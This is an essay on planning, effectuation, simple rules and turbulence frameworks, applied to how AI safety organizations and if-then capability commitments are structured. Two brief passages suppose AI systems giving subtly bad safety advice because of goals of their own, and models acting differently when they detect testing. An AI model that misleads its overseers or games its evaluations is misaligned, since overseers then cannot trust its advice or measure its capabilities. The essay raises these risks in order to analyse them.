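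Kitcher's model warns against putting everyone on the favourite theory, which can happen whether researchers follow a plan or a fashion, so it isn't really an argument against a planner. Kitcher introduces the problem by imagining a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to theories, and a monarch who knew these numbers could send 13 people to A and 7 to B. The Manhattan Project, which was planned, tried several ways of making material for a bomb at the same time. The model also makes three assumptions that may not hold in AI safety, namely that researchers agree on their goal, have a fair idea of the odds, and can recognize a correct answer when they get one.

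### How much researchers should share

In papers published in 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how communication affects this diversity. In his computer models, each simulated researcher repeatedly chooses between two methods, sees how well the chosen one works, and learns the results of the researchers they are connected to. If everyone sees every result, early bad luck with the better method can make the whole group give it up, and because nobody tries it again, nobody finds out that it was better. If each researcher sees only a few others' results, somebody is more likely to keep using the better method long enough to find out. The less connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often.

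Stubbornness had a similar effect in Zollman's models, although a group that was both stubborn and poorly connected could stay divided for too long. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the methods are difficult to tell apart, and that otherwise sharing more is better.

Other models also favour a mixture of researchers. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of several of them, finds that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences between researchers. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated mavericks and followers and reported that the mavericks made the followers more productive. But in 2015 Jason Alexander and colleagues traced conclusions in that paper to errors.

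Zollman's warning probably applies to AI safety, where many people read the same forums and the methods are hard to compare. The warning conflicts with Polanyi's advice to let everyone see the whole puzzle. One compromise is to publish results widely but leave funding decisions to people who disagree with one another. This would keep some unpopular work going but make agreement slower, and the delay would do more harm if superintelligence is close, as Kokotajlo believes, than if Ball is right.

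### Could AI do the planning?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's case. Their model has a head office and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. When managers can't pass on what they know about their neighbourhoods, it is better for them to own their cafés, because ownership gives them more reason to find out what customers like. AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that head office can use, and it lets head office process far more data at once.

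They express the effect of processing power as a condition. Once head office can get the local knowledge, central ownership is sure to be better if

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of cafés and K is the number head office can keep track of. The multiplier λ is how many times as much a manager's extra effort is worth when head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the fraction of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could get without head office. With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination has to make effort about 2.5 times as valuable if head office can keep track of five cafés, but only about 1.25 times as valuable if AI lets it keep track of all ten.

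Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take their evidence mostly from retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The market share of the four largest American retailers has grown from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. This is weak evidence about research, because most of it happened before modern AI and a shop finds out the same day whether its cookies have sold. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, which fairly describes AI safety at the moment.

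The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI, disagrees with them. Its essay *AI won't fix central planning* relies partly on *tacit knowledge*, Polanyi's term for what people know but can't put into words. A bank manager talking to a borrower may sense that something is wrong without being able to list the clues. A dataset of such meetings would contain only what somebody had decided to record. This may be true of today's data, but it is risky to bet that AI will never learn such knowledge. The essay acknowledges that cars now drive themselves, although Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't replace.

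Its better argument is Hayek's point about discovery. In 1979 Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman against the objections of the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so even a very good AI might not have found that demand in the survey data. However, Morita made the decision from the top of Sony, so his story is a reason to have many companies but not to let the staff of each one decide.

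A central body with good AI could also run experiments, perhaps on thousands of ideas at once. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* argues that centralized projects run fewer experiments, judge them by what their leaders can see and value, and fail completely when they fail. Cheap AI systems that do research could remove the limit on the number of experiments. The results would still be judged by what leaders can see and value, because somebody at the centre would decide which ones to pursue.

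The case for many separate trials also has a limit. An entrepreneur who bets wrong loses their own money, as the Cosmos Institute points out, but a company that loses control of a powerful AI system could harm everyone else.

A central planner for AI safety, unlike a planner of cafés, would also have the problem of asking AI systems how to make AI systems safe. If those systems gave subtly bad advice, whether by mistake or because they had goals of their own, the whole field would follow it. Several organizations working separately would be more likely to notice the bad advice, provided they didn't all ask the same model.

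## How founders act without a forecast

Someone starting an organization usually has little money, no staff and no past results to forecast from. Saras Sarasvathy, who studies entrepreneurship at the University of Virginia, asked how experienced founders decide what to do in that position. She called their approach *effectuation*, which means choosing goals based on the means at hand and the partners who commit, rather than on a forecast.

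According to the abstract of her 2001 article (reproduced in the *Effectuation Publications Library*), effectuation rests on a logic of control, and its opposite, *causation*, on a logic of prediction. Someone who reasons causally picks a goal and then looks for the best means of reaching it, while someone who reasons effectually starts with the means and picks among the goals they allow. *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (Dew, Read and colleagues, 2009) compares a chef who cooks from a recipe with one who looks at the ingredients in the kitchen and imagines a meal. Ansoff's planning procedure is causal because it begins with a profit target.

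### Five principles and a cycle

Suppose the engineer who built the small pump leaves to start her own company. A marketing textbook would tell her to define a market, divide it into segments, estimate what each is worth and raise enough money to serve the best one. *The Five Principles of Effectuation*, a guide for would-be founders, recommends a quite different approach.

The first principle, "bird in hand", is to begin with who she is, what she knows and who she knows. She understands pumps and is friendly with one greenhouse owner, so she starts there.

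The second is *affordable loss*. Suppose her company would earn $1 million if it succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed. With a 20 percent chance of success, she would gain $120,000 on average, but with a 5 percent chance she would lose $45,000. She has no idea which chance is closer to the truth. But she knows whether she could bear to lose $30,000 and a year's work, so she looks for a way to start that risks no more than that. How much she can bear to lose depends more on her circumstances than on the pump, and might be different if she had a baby.

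The third, "crazy quilt", is to build the venture with partners who commit something to it. The greenhouse owner offers to pay in advance for ten pumps if they can also mix fertilizer into the water. She takes his wishes more seriously than a survey of a hundred strangers because he is paying.

The fourth, "lemonade", is to make use of surprises. If one batch of pumps runs much too slowly, she might look for somebody who wants slow pumps, such as an aquarium shop, before scrapping them.

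The last principle, "pilot in the plane", is to rely more on what people can control than on what they can predict. The founder doesn't need to forecast demand for fertilizer pumps if she can sign up enough customers herself.

The principles work together as a cycle. The greenhouse owner's commitment gives the founder new means, including his money and contacts, but also a new goal, and she is no longer free to build any pump she likes. She looks again at what she has, talks to more people and repeats the cycle. Surprises likewise add possibilities and restrict her choices. After enough rounds, the goal settles. She acts deliberately in every round, but the company she ends up with is largely emergent.

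### What the experts said aloud

Sarasvathy developed the theory from a study of 27 American founders in the late 1990s. Each had started at least one company, stayed with it for ten years or more and taken a company public. On average they had started seven companies. She invited 190 people from two lists of successful entrepreneurs, and 45 agreed to take part. She gave the founders an imaginary product, a computer game about starting a business, and asked them to think aloud as they solved ten problems in bringing it to market.

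Sarasvathy sorted 235 of the founders' statements about how they would research the market. The founders proposed conventional research such as surveys in only 24 of them, and systematic testing in 35. She classed the other 176, or 75 percent, as effectuation. The founders all started with the same product but ended up with 18 different markets. When she gave them figures in which adults were the most valuable customers, only 7 of the 27 chose adults, while 13 chose no customer group and picked a sales channel or a partner instead.

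Sarasvathy defined her third category as a catch-all for whatever did not fit the other two, including gut feeling. The 75 percent is therefore good evidence that these founders distrusted market research, but weaker evidence that they shared a method. They also varied a lot. By her counts, 13 of the 27 had more than three quarters of their statements in the effectuation category, and one had none.

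The original study had no comparison group. Dew and colleagues, including Sarasvathy, later gave some of the same problems to 37 MBA students, few of whom had started a company.

| What they did | Experts | MBA students |
|---|---|---|
| Worried about costs or the money available | 89% | 43% |
| Considered the venture as a whole, beyond the question asked | 78% | 11% |
| Said they did not believe the market forecasts | 56% | 5% |
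| Mentioned possible partnerships | 55% | 10% |
| Proposed a group of customers that the data left out | 44% | 5% |

The two groups hardly differed in how often they relied on intuition, so the experts weren't just guessing with more confidence.

The differences are large, but their cause is unclear. The experts were much older and talked more, which gave them more chances to mention things. The students were also learning market research in their courses, and Dew and colleagues suspect that this training explains part of the difference. The problems contained no unexpected events, so the study did not test how people use surprises. Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise in *Microfoundations for New Market Creation* with expert managers as the comparison group, which partly addresses the objection about age and experience.

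Neither comparison includes founders who reasoned effectually and failed. Sarasvathy answers that expertise is different from success, since a chess master can lose a game. But she recruited her experts from lists of successful people, so the studies can't show whether effectuation helped them succeed.

### Does it work?

Read, Song and Smit (2009), in *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance*, combined data on 9,897 new ventures from articles in one journal and linked three of the principles of effectuation to better performance. This is encouraging, but a founder with useful knowledge and contacts would probably do better however she reasoned, and partners prefer to join ventures that already look promising. In 2021, another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of effectuation*, still described the data on performance as "scattered and controversial".

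Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper (2015) made the most thorough attack on the theory in *Effectuation as Ineffectual?*. They thought much of it was old or obvious. In their view, anyone short of money and information will try to save money and gather information, so observing that founders do so hardly confirms a theory. They also complained that it leaves out both competitors and the possibility that partners will take advantage of the founder. And they cited research in which new firms that planned were more likely to survive, although Dew and colleagues mention two studies of business planning with opposite findings.

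Arend and colleagues also doubted that control can replace prediction, since a driver controls a car only by constantly predicting where it will go. This seems right, but the objection is less serious than they suggest. The engineer has to predict that the greenhouse owner will pay his bill, which is much easier than predicting how many pumps greenhouse owners will buy in five years.

Sarasvathy and three colleagues answered in *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* (2016). They had found 85 relevant works that the critics did not cite, including 28 empirical studies, though many of these covered fewer than ten cases. They also said that the critics should have asked when and for whom effectuation is useful, rather than whether it is true. But a founder who asks whether effectuation is useful still needs evidence that it works better than something else. Sarasvathy's group concedes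 that researchers still need to work out when founders should switch to ordinary planning.

In her 2001 article, Sarasvathy expected effectuation to make failure quicker and cheaper, but not less likely. Both admirers and critics tend to overlook this modest claim.

### An institute that changed its purpose

AI safety founders often work in the conditions effectuation is meant for, since they have few means and can't forecast what AI will look like when their work is done. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field, has moved far from its original goal.

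The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old, founded it with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, two internet entrepreneurs. In blog posts in 2008, he explained that he had expected any sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what was right and do it. As a precaution, he began studying how to give an AI good values. Over the next few years he came to think that this was the main problem, and that hurrying would be a disaster.

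New people and money changed what the institute did about the problem. In 2006, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel, it helped start a conference called the Singularity Summit. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as a visiting fellow in 2011 and was running the institute by the end of that year. Under him, it sold the conference and its old name, became MIRI, and concentrated on mathematical research. Nate Soares, a Google engineer, attended one of its research workshops, joined the staff in 2014, and became executive director in 2015. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

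Much of this looks like the effectual cycle. Muehlhauser and Soares brought their own skills and ended up deciding how the institute used them, and nobody in 2000 could have planned for either of them. But the most important change, from building AI quickly to preventing a disaster, doesn't fit the theory well. Neither a partner's request nor a failed trial prompted it. Yudkowsky changed his mind by thinking about what would happen if his plan succeeded, which is a kind of prediction. His account has the same weakness as the Honda executives' recollections, because he wrote it years after most of the events.

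### Help for new founders

Founders now have more help than Yudkowsky had. The nonprofit Catalyze Impact helps people who want to start AI safety organizations find co-founders, advisers and first funders, and it ran an incubation programme in London in the winter of 2024–25. Seldon Lab, in San Francisco, supports start-ups working on AI safety and security. Halcyon Futures makes grants to new projects and invests in companies. BlueDot Impact mainly runs courses, but it has also run short, intensive programmes where people develop ideas for new organizations.

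Some of these programmes are fairly effectual, because they look for capable people who may not have chosen a project yet. They also increase what a founder can afford to lose. Someone with a family and no savings may be able to spend six months on an idea if a grant covers the rent, and a funder with thirty such projects can accept that most will fail.

They could also check a founder's plans for risks to other people, which the principle of affordable loss leaves out. But investors will want the companies they fund to sell something, so a programme that relies on investors will probably produce more products that AI companies want to buy than research that might persuade those companies to slow down.

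### Losses that other people bear

The engineer can choose how much to invest in her pump company, but that doesn't limit the harm if a pump electrocutes someone. Arend and colleagues make a similar point about lawsuits, where damages may far exceed what the founder meant to risk. If her company can't pay in full, the victims bear the rest.

Yudkowsky's original project would easily have passed the test of affordable loss, since the Atkinses could spare the money and he was willing to give his time. Yet by 2008 he believed he could have destroyed the world if he had been able to build the machine he wanted. A founder applying the test would have counted a few years' expenses but not the risk to everyone else. The project did no such harm, mainly because it never came close to working.

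Most AI safety projects are much less dangerous than that. If a course for new researchers attracts no students, its founders and funders lose some time and money. But a team that trains a model to deceive people, or collects ways around a company's safeguards, could hurt others if its work leaked. Its founders would need to ask what outsiders could lose if the project failed, or if it succeeded and somebody misused the results. Answering that requires at least a rough forecast, so effectuation can't replace prediction here, even if it is a good way to choose a first project.

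### Partners who change the goal

In effectuation, the people who commit early help decide what the venture is for. Dew and colleagues say that "who comes on board determines what can be and needs to be done". Their influence is usually harmless for a pump company. If greenhouse owners persuade the engineer to make fertilizer pumps, she makes what her customers want.

An AI safety organization is different because most of the people it is meant to protect aren't its partners. They can't offer it money or computing power, and many have never heard of it. AI companies can offer it money, computing power, access to their models and well-paid jobs for its staff. Each commitment from a company would add to the organization's means and restrict its goals a little. A group that started by asking whether a model should exist could end up helping to improve it, even if everyone acted in good faith.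 Larger organizations face the same pressure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later took billions of dollars from investors.

Refusing all contact with AI companies would also rule out some useful work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, grew out of a project that Beth Barnes led at the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded to do theoretical research. It could run its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access before release. METR says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Declining payment removes one source of pressure, but a company can still withdraw access from a tester whose findings it dislikes.

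Founders can reduce this risk by settling a few terms before the first partner arrives, such as whose money they will refuse and whether they may publish unwelcome results. These limits would work like a small umbrella strategy, leaving the founders free to change their projects as people and opportunities turn up. Such terms are easier to insist on before the organization depends on a company for most of its work.

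## Simple rules and matching strategy to turbulence

Kathleen Eisenhardt, who studies strategy at Stanford University, thinks that organizations in unpredictable markets do best with *simple rules*, a few fixed rules that guide fast decisions and leave the rest open. For example, a founder might decide in advance whose money she will refuse. Ansoff instead advised managers to judge how turbulent their surroundings were and build an organization to match. Both ideas apply to the promises that AI companies make about dangerous capabilities.

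### Eight computer firms

In the mid-1980s the microcomputer industry was changing so quickly that managers' information was often wrong or out of date. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examines how executives at eight microcomputer firms made large decisions, such as whether to develop a new product. Eisenhardt's research group interviewed every member of each firm's top team and combined their accounts into a timeline. She measured speed as the time from the first deliberate action, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act.

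Four of the firms Eisenhardt studied took between six weeks and four months to make their decisions, and the other four took between six and eighteen months. She found that the fast firms used more information and considered more options than the slow ones, and that powerful bosses were sometimes fast and sometimes slow. Many scholars would have expected the fast firms to use less information, consider fewer options and leave the choice to a powerful boss.

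The fast teams used information about the present. At a firm she called Zap, executives checked orders every day and engineering schedules every week. Executives at Omicron, one of the slow firms, spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

The fast teams also compared options side by side. When Zap was running short of cash, it negotiated with several possible partners while also looking into bank loans, venture capital and a public stock offering. When its first-choice partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second. Executives at Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on one product idea and had no alternative when it failed.

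All the fast teams settled disagreements by what one executive called "consensus with qualification". Everyone tried to agree, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. Presidential waited for full agreement, which one of its executives said "essentially gave everyone veto power". Fast chief executives also relied on one or two very experienced advisers, and their teams worked out budgets and fallback plans while deciding. Zap set milestones that would trigger its sale of shares.

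The fast firms later did better, while one of the slow ones went bankrupt within a year. Eisenhardt called the evidence for this link tenuous, and she was right. She used the same eight firms to form her conclusions and to support them, and good management may explain both the fast decisions and the higher computer sales. Omicron is slightly better evidence, because its decisions became faster and its sales rose by 50 percent under a new chief executive, though he made other changes too.

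### Five kinds of rule

Eisenhardt and Sull (2001), in *Strategy as Simple Rules*, recommended that managers in such markets pick a small number of important processes, such as buying other companies, and write two to seven rules for each. The table lists their five kinds of rule, with an example of each and an invented equivalent from AI safety.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | Company example | Possible AI safety example |
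|---|---|---|---|
| How-to | How to carry out the process | Dell: split a business in two when its revenue reaches $1 billion | Have an outsider review every safety test |
| Boundary | Which opportunities to consider | Cisco: buy only companies with at most 75 employees, 75 percent of them engineers | Take no money from a company whose models you test |
| Priority | Which opportunities come first | Intel: allocate factory capacity by a product's gross margin | Fund work that has no other funder first |
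| Timing | When to act | Nortel: develop a product in less than 18 months | Repeat the tests every three months |
| Exit | When to stop | Oticon: end a project if a key member leaves for another one | Drop a safeguard that outsiders have broken twice |

A later list from The Uncertainty Project adds coordination rules, for when several actors have to work together. AI companies would need some of these if they wanted to slow down at the same time.

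A useful rule excludes some options. Eisenhardt and Sull describe a Western bank in Russia that told its staff to choose investments that were undervalued and likely to grow. Nobody would argue for the opposite, so the rule didn't help new employees. An AI company's promise to "develop AI responsibly" has the same problem.

They also found that good rules mostly come from mistakes. Yahoo signed an exclusive deal with a credit card company, paid a lot to get out of it, and then banned exclusive deals. Varied experience helps too. In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The Power of Simpler Strategy*, Christopher Bingham, who has studied such rules with Eisenhardt, compares executives to parents who over-generalize from their first child. An AI company whose safeguards have worked on one generation of models could over-generalize in the same way.

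The article's longest example of success is Enron, the American energy company. Enron's traders had two rules. They had to offset each trade with another, so that the company wasn't exposed to large losses, and report their profit or loss every day. The article came out in January 2001, and Enron went bankrupt that December after its executives had hidden debts and exaggerated profits, which the traders' rules did nothing to prevent. Enron's collapse is a good reason to be careful with evidence from companies that researchers chose because they were doing well, though it doesn't show that simple rules are a bad idea.

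### How many actions to fix in advance

Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham (2009), in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules*, used a computer simulation to study how much a firm should decide beforehand. Business opportunities arrive at random over 200 time steps, and each has ten features, each either 1 or 0. The firm's rules fix some of its ten actions and leave the others open. The rule 0?1?10???0, for example, fixes five. For each open action, the firm improvises by choosing 1 or 0 at random.

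If enough of the ten actions match the opportunity (at least six, for example), the firm captures it and collects a payoff. The firm has limited attention in each time step, and improvising uses more of it than following a rule, so a firm that improvises nearly everything runs out sooner.

On average over 50 runs, firms did best when three of the ten actions were fixed. Performance fell steeply with fewer fixed actions and only gradually with more, so a firm that is unsure should choose too much structure over too little. The extra rules may not suit every opportunity, but they still save attention.

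Davis and colleagues then varied the environment in four ways. Firms did better when opportunities came faster, and worse when each one required more correct actions. They also did worse when opportunities were hard to perceive accurately, though the exact amount of structure then mattered less. Only the fourth factor, unpredictability, changed the best amount of structure. Opportunities are unpredictable when their features follow no pattern. If most features are 1s, the firm can write rules with mostly 1s, but if 1s and 0s are equally common, there is no pattern to copy.

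They summarized the results with a formula for performance:

P = ln(ux) / (ux)

Here x is the number of fixed actions and u is unpredictability, which runs from 0 to 1. They calculate u from the shares of 1s and 0s (p), using a standard measure of disorder, u = −Σ p log<sub>2</sub> p. Performance is highest when x = e/u, where e is about 2.72. The table applies this formula to three levels of unpredictability.

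| Share of the more common feature | Unpredictability (u) | Best number of fixed actions | Range within 10 percent of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 5.8 | 3.9 to 9.8 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 3.8 | 2.6 to 6.4 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 4.6 |

As the pattern disappears, the best number of fixed actions and the width of the workable range both fall by about half. In the simulation itself, a broad plateau turns into a sharp peak. The formula also reproduces the simulation's heavier penalty for fixing too few actions than for fixing too many. In the bottom row, a firm that fixes only one action achieves nothing, while a firm that fixes all ten still gets 63 percent of the best result. But Davis and colleagues chose the formula to fit their theory and the simulation, so it isn't independent evidence for either.

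The model also understates the harm that failure can do. A failed attempt uses up some of the firm's attention, but it never destroys the firm or hurts anyone else. When unpredictability was high, firms in the model made some very large mistakes at every level of structure, including the best one. Davis and colleagues suggest that in predictable environments, organizations such as nuclear power plants can use extensive rules to prevent mistakes with little loss of performance. A company building advanced AI may need to avoid mistakes as badly as a nuclear plant does, but in surroundings as unpredictable as a start-up's, and the model offers no good structure for that combination.

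### Ansoff's turbulence scale

Ansoff thought that no single way of making strategy suits every firm, and that the strategy a firm needs depends on *environmental turbulence*, meaning how fast, new and unpredictable the changes around it are. Thinkers50 lists these claims as the first two elements of his "Strategic Success Paradigm". Ansoff divided turbulence into five levels, each with its own suitable strategy and organization.

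| Level | Environment | Matching strategy | Matching organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repetitive | The same events recur | Repeat what worked before | Suppresses change |
| 2. Expanding | Slow, steady growth | React in small steps | Adapts when it has to |
| 3. Changing | Faster, but trends continue | Extend the trends and prepare | Looks for familiar kinds of change |
| 4. Discontinuous | Breaks with the past, partly foreseeable | Make new moves based on expected futures | Looks for new kinds of change |
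| 5. Surprising | New events with little or no warning | Invent products and ways of working | Creates change itself |

The strategy column shows what Ansoff called *aggressiveness*, which is how far a firm's moves depart from its past ones. The last column shows the firm's capability, or *responsiveness*. Under his success hypothesis, a firm earns most when both match the level of turbulence around it, so a firm that is too bold or too timid for its surroundings should do badly.

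Managers can calculate the gaps by scoring turbulence, strategy and capability from 1 to 5. Suppose the pump company's directors expect foreign competitors with electronic pumps. They rate the coming changes 5 for novelty, 4 for speed and 3 for unpredictability, which gives an average turbulence of 4. They give the company's strategy a 3. They give its capability a 2 because it has no electronics engineers.

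Strategy gap = |4 − 3| = 1

Capability gap = |4 − 2| = 2

The larger gap is in capability, so the directors should hire engineers before they announce a bolder strategy. A water company with a turbulence of 2 and a strategy of 4 would have a strategy gap of 2 in the other direction, and should probably adopt a less aggressive strategy.

Ansoff could cite research supporting this hypothesis, much of it by doctoral students he taught in San Diego. In 1993 he and several of them published a summary titled "Empirical proof of a paradigmic theory of strategic success behaviors".

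"Proof" is too strong a word. Like many of the planning surveys, studies of this kind usually compare firms at one point in time and rely on managers' own ratings. A manager whose firm is losing money may decide afterwards that it was too slow for its market. The researchers also had an obvious interest in their supervisor's theory. Adding more firms wouldn't fix either problem, but independent researchers could by measuring the gaps first and the profits several years later.

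One problem with the scale is that managers have to judge in advance how surprising the future will be. A later paper, *Entropy*, applied the scale to various situations, found that it missed certain strategic surprises, and proposed a modified version. Averaging also hides differences that may be important. In the simulation by Davis and colleagues, greater unpredictability lowered the best amount of structure and greater speed left it unchanged, but either could raise a firm's turbulence score from 3 to 4.

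Still, the exercise can be useful in AI safety. Imagine a government institute that tests AI models and rates the turbulence it faces at 5. It scores its strategy at 4 because it keeps inventing new kinds of test, and its capability at 2 because it needs nine months to hire anyone. The institute has a strategy gap of 1 and a capability gap of 3, so it should work on hiring before it writes a more ambitious strategy. This seems sensible whether or not the success hypothesis is true.

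A single score for the whole AI safety field would make much less sense, because someone drafting liability law and someone defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks face very different rates of change.

### If-then commitments as simple rules

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system reaches a stated level of capability. A company might promise, for example, that if one of its models could help a person with little training make a biological weapon, it would not release that model until it had safeguards that experts could not easily get around. It might also promise to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft, and to hold the model back until it could.

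The first part is a boundary rule, and a promise to stop training would be an exit rule. The company also needs a timing rule for how often it will test. It can still decide everything else, including how it trains the model, which safeguards it builds and what it sells. This makes such commitments easier to agree on than a general limit on AI. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept the promise because they expect it to have little effect until then.

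A company that makes such a promise has to measure what its models can do now, much as Zap's executives watched their orders. But it can't avoid forecasting altogether, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company scores its models from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous skills and believes that 80 is the danger level. It tests every two months, needs four months to build safeguards, and sees scores rise by 5 points a month. The test may also understate a model's ability by 10 points. To have the safeguards ready in time, the company must start work on them at this score:

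80 − 5 × (2 + 4) − 10 = 40

If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the starting score falls to 10, and the company should begin on the safeguards almost at once. If it also tests every month and has safeguards that it can install within a month, it can wait until the score reaches 80 − 10 × (1 + 1) − 10 = 50. Ansoff's interest in capability is helpful here because a company that prepares in advance can wait for better evidence.

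### When nobody can measure the trigger

Stanford News (2015) describes the investor Gerald Loeb, who sold an investment whenever it lost 10 percent of its value. The rule helped him avoid steep losses in the crash of 1929, partly because he could look up the price.

Researchers can't let a beginner try to make a weapon with a model's help, so they test the model with written questions or harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. A model may do worse on these tests than it would for a determined user with better prompts and tools, and it may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. But a model can also do well on every question and still be little help in a real laboratory, where much of the difficulty is practical. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can't show how much more capable the next one is.

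When test results are unclear, the commitment's default assumption determines whether precautions apply. If precautions start only after the company has shown that a model is dangerous, it can avoid them by testing badly. For serious risks, it is better to require precautions until the company has shown that the model is below the danger level, which gives it a reason to test well. The company will then sometimes pay for safeguards on a harmless model.

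The company's own experts may also disagree about a result. Under consensus with qualification, the chief executive would decide. That suited computer firms, where delay was the main danger, but a chief executive who wants to launch a model is a poor judge of whether it is too dangerous to launch. The company could instead give the decision to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. Or it could let any of a few named experts delay a release by, say, 30 days, so that the others have time to check the objection but no one has a permanent veto.

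### When the author can rewrite the rule

A company that writes its own commitment can usually change it. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since publishing the first version in September 2023. Changing a rule isn't always a bad sign. Eisenhardt and Sull describe Banc One, an American bank that bought more than 100 regional banks and let each run itself. This worked well until competitors cut costs by combining operations, and Banc One was left with a lot of duplicated work. The first capability thresholds for AI were bound to be partly wrong, and refusing to correct them would also be a mistake.

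Eisenhardt and Sull advise managers to suspect that their rules are stale when growth slows or the share price falls behind competitors'. This is reasonable for a rule about buying banks, but it is bad advice for a safety commitment. A company that is falling behind has the most to gain from weakening its precautions, and its executives will find it easiest to believe that the precautions were excessive.

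A company could make this harder by adopting a rule that it can strengthen a commitment immediately but can weaken it only after six months' notice, with published reasons and no exception for a model already in training. It could also let an outside body refuse a change. A government could go further and put the commitment into law, though legislators might then be slow to correct a bad threshold.

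Fixing the wording doesn't settle who runs the tests. A company that controls both the tests and the reports can leave its commitment unchanged and never find that a model has reached the trigger. Outsiders would need enough access to run the tests themselves, and permission to publish a result the company doesn't like.

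## The Cynefin framework and small experiments

Ansoff asked managers to score how turbulent their surroundings were. In 1999 Dave Snowden, then at IBM, began developing a framework based instead on whether anyone can predict what an action will cause. He named it Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in), after a Welsh word that roughly means habitat. Where nobody can predict this, he recommends *safe-to-fail experiments*, trials small enough that their failure does limited, recoverable harm.

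### Four domains and a state of confusion

Management theory often assumes that managers can find the causes and effects in human affairs and use them to work out the best practice. Kurtz and Snowden (2003), in *The new dynamics of strategy*, thought this was true only in some situations, so they sorted situations into domains. Most of the examples below come from Snowden and Boone (2007), *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, which brought the framework to a wide audience of managers. The domains' 2003 names are in brackets.

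| Domain | Cause and effect | Order of action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (known) | Obvious to any reasonable person | Sense, categorize, respond | A borrower pays too little, and a clerk follows the terms of the loan |
| Complicated (knowable) | Experts can discover them | Sense, analyze, respond | An engine knocks, and a mechanic works out why |
| Complex (complex) | Make sense only afterwards, and may not repeat | Probe, sense, respond | YouTube's founders see what people do with the site and build on it |
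| Chaotic (chaos) | Nobody can make them out in the time available | Act, sense, respond | New York's mayor gives direct orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| Confused (disorder) | Nobody knows which domain applies | Split the problem and sort the parts | The first hours of most crises |

Snowden and Boone changed "known" and "knowable" to "simple" and "complicated". Snowden later replaced "simple" with "obvious" and then with "clear", and "disorder" became "confused".

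Snowden and Boone explain the difference between complicated and complex by comparing a Ferrari with a rainforest. An expert mechanic can take the car apart and put it back together unchanged, but a rainforest keeps changing while people study it. Kurtz and Snowden tell a story about West Point graduates who had to manage playtime at a kindergarten. The graduates set objectives and prepared backup plans, but the result was chaos. Experienced teachers let the children play freely at first, then encourage the games they like and break up the ones they don't.

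One event can belong to several domains. After seven people were murdered at a restaurant near Chicago in 1993, the deputy police chief, Walter Gasior, had to calm the first panic (chaotic), keep his department running (clear), call in experts (complicated) and reassure the town over the following weeks (complex). To reassure the town, he held a forum where parents, students and business owners could share their worries, because people might not have believed an expert who just told them they were safe.

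Snowden and Boone also warn leaders against staying in crisis mode. Rudy Giuliani's commanding style worked very well on September 11, but people criticized him for using it in his ordinary work as mayor and for suggesting that the city postpone elections.

### Several experiments at once

In a field guide to crises published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Snowden and Rancati (2021) describe how to choose experiments. Decision-makers list what they could change. They keep only the changes whose effects they can monitor, and then only those where they could quickly expand a success or limit a failure. They run several of the remaining experiments in parallel, whereas Lindblom's officials took one small step at a time.

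Suppose a nonprofit wants experienced software engineers to move into AI safety research but doesn't know what is stopping them. The engineers might need money, guidance or a suitable problem. The nonprofit could offer each of these to a separate group of ten engineers for three months, after first agreeing on which results matter.

| Experiment | Expand if | Stop if | How to expand | How to stop |
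|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for one day of research a week | At least 5 finish a project | Fewer than 2 finish | Offer 40 more grants | Let the grants run out |
| Arrange a weekly call with a mentor | At least 5 finish | Fewer than 2 finish, or mentors quit | Recruit more mentors | End the calls |
| Hand out a list of small open problems | At least 5 finish | Fewer than 2 finish | Publish the list | Withdraw the list |

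If two to four engineers finish, the nonprofit repeats the experiment, because ten people is a small group. A remedy that gets half of all engineers to finish would reach the target of five out of ten only 62 percent of the time, so a single trial would often miss a good idea. With the same remedy, fewer than two would finish only about 1 percent of the time, so the nonprofit would hardly ever stop a good experiment after one trial. A remedy that works for one engineer in five would reach the target about 3 percent of the time.

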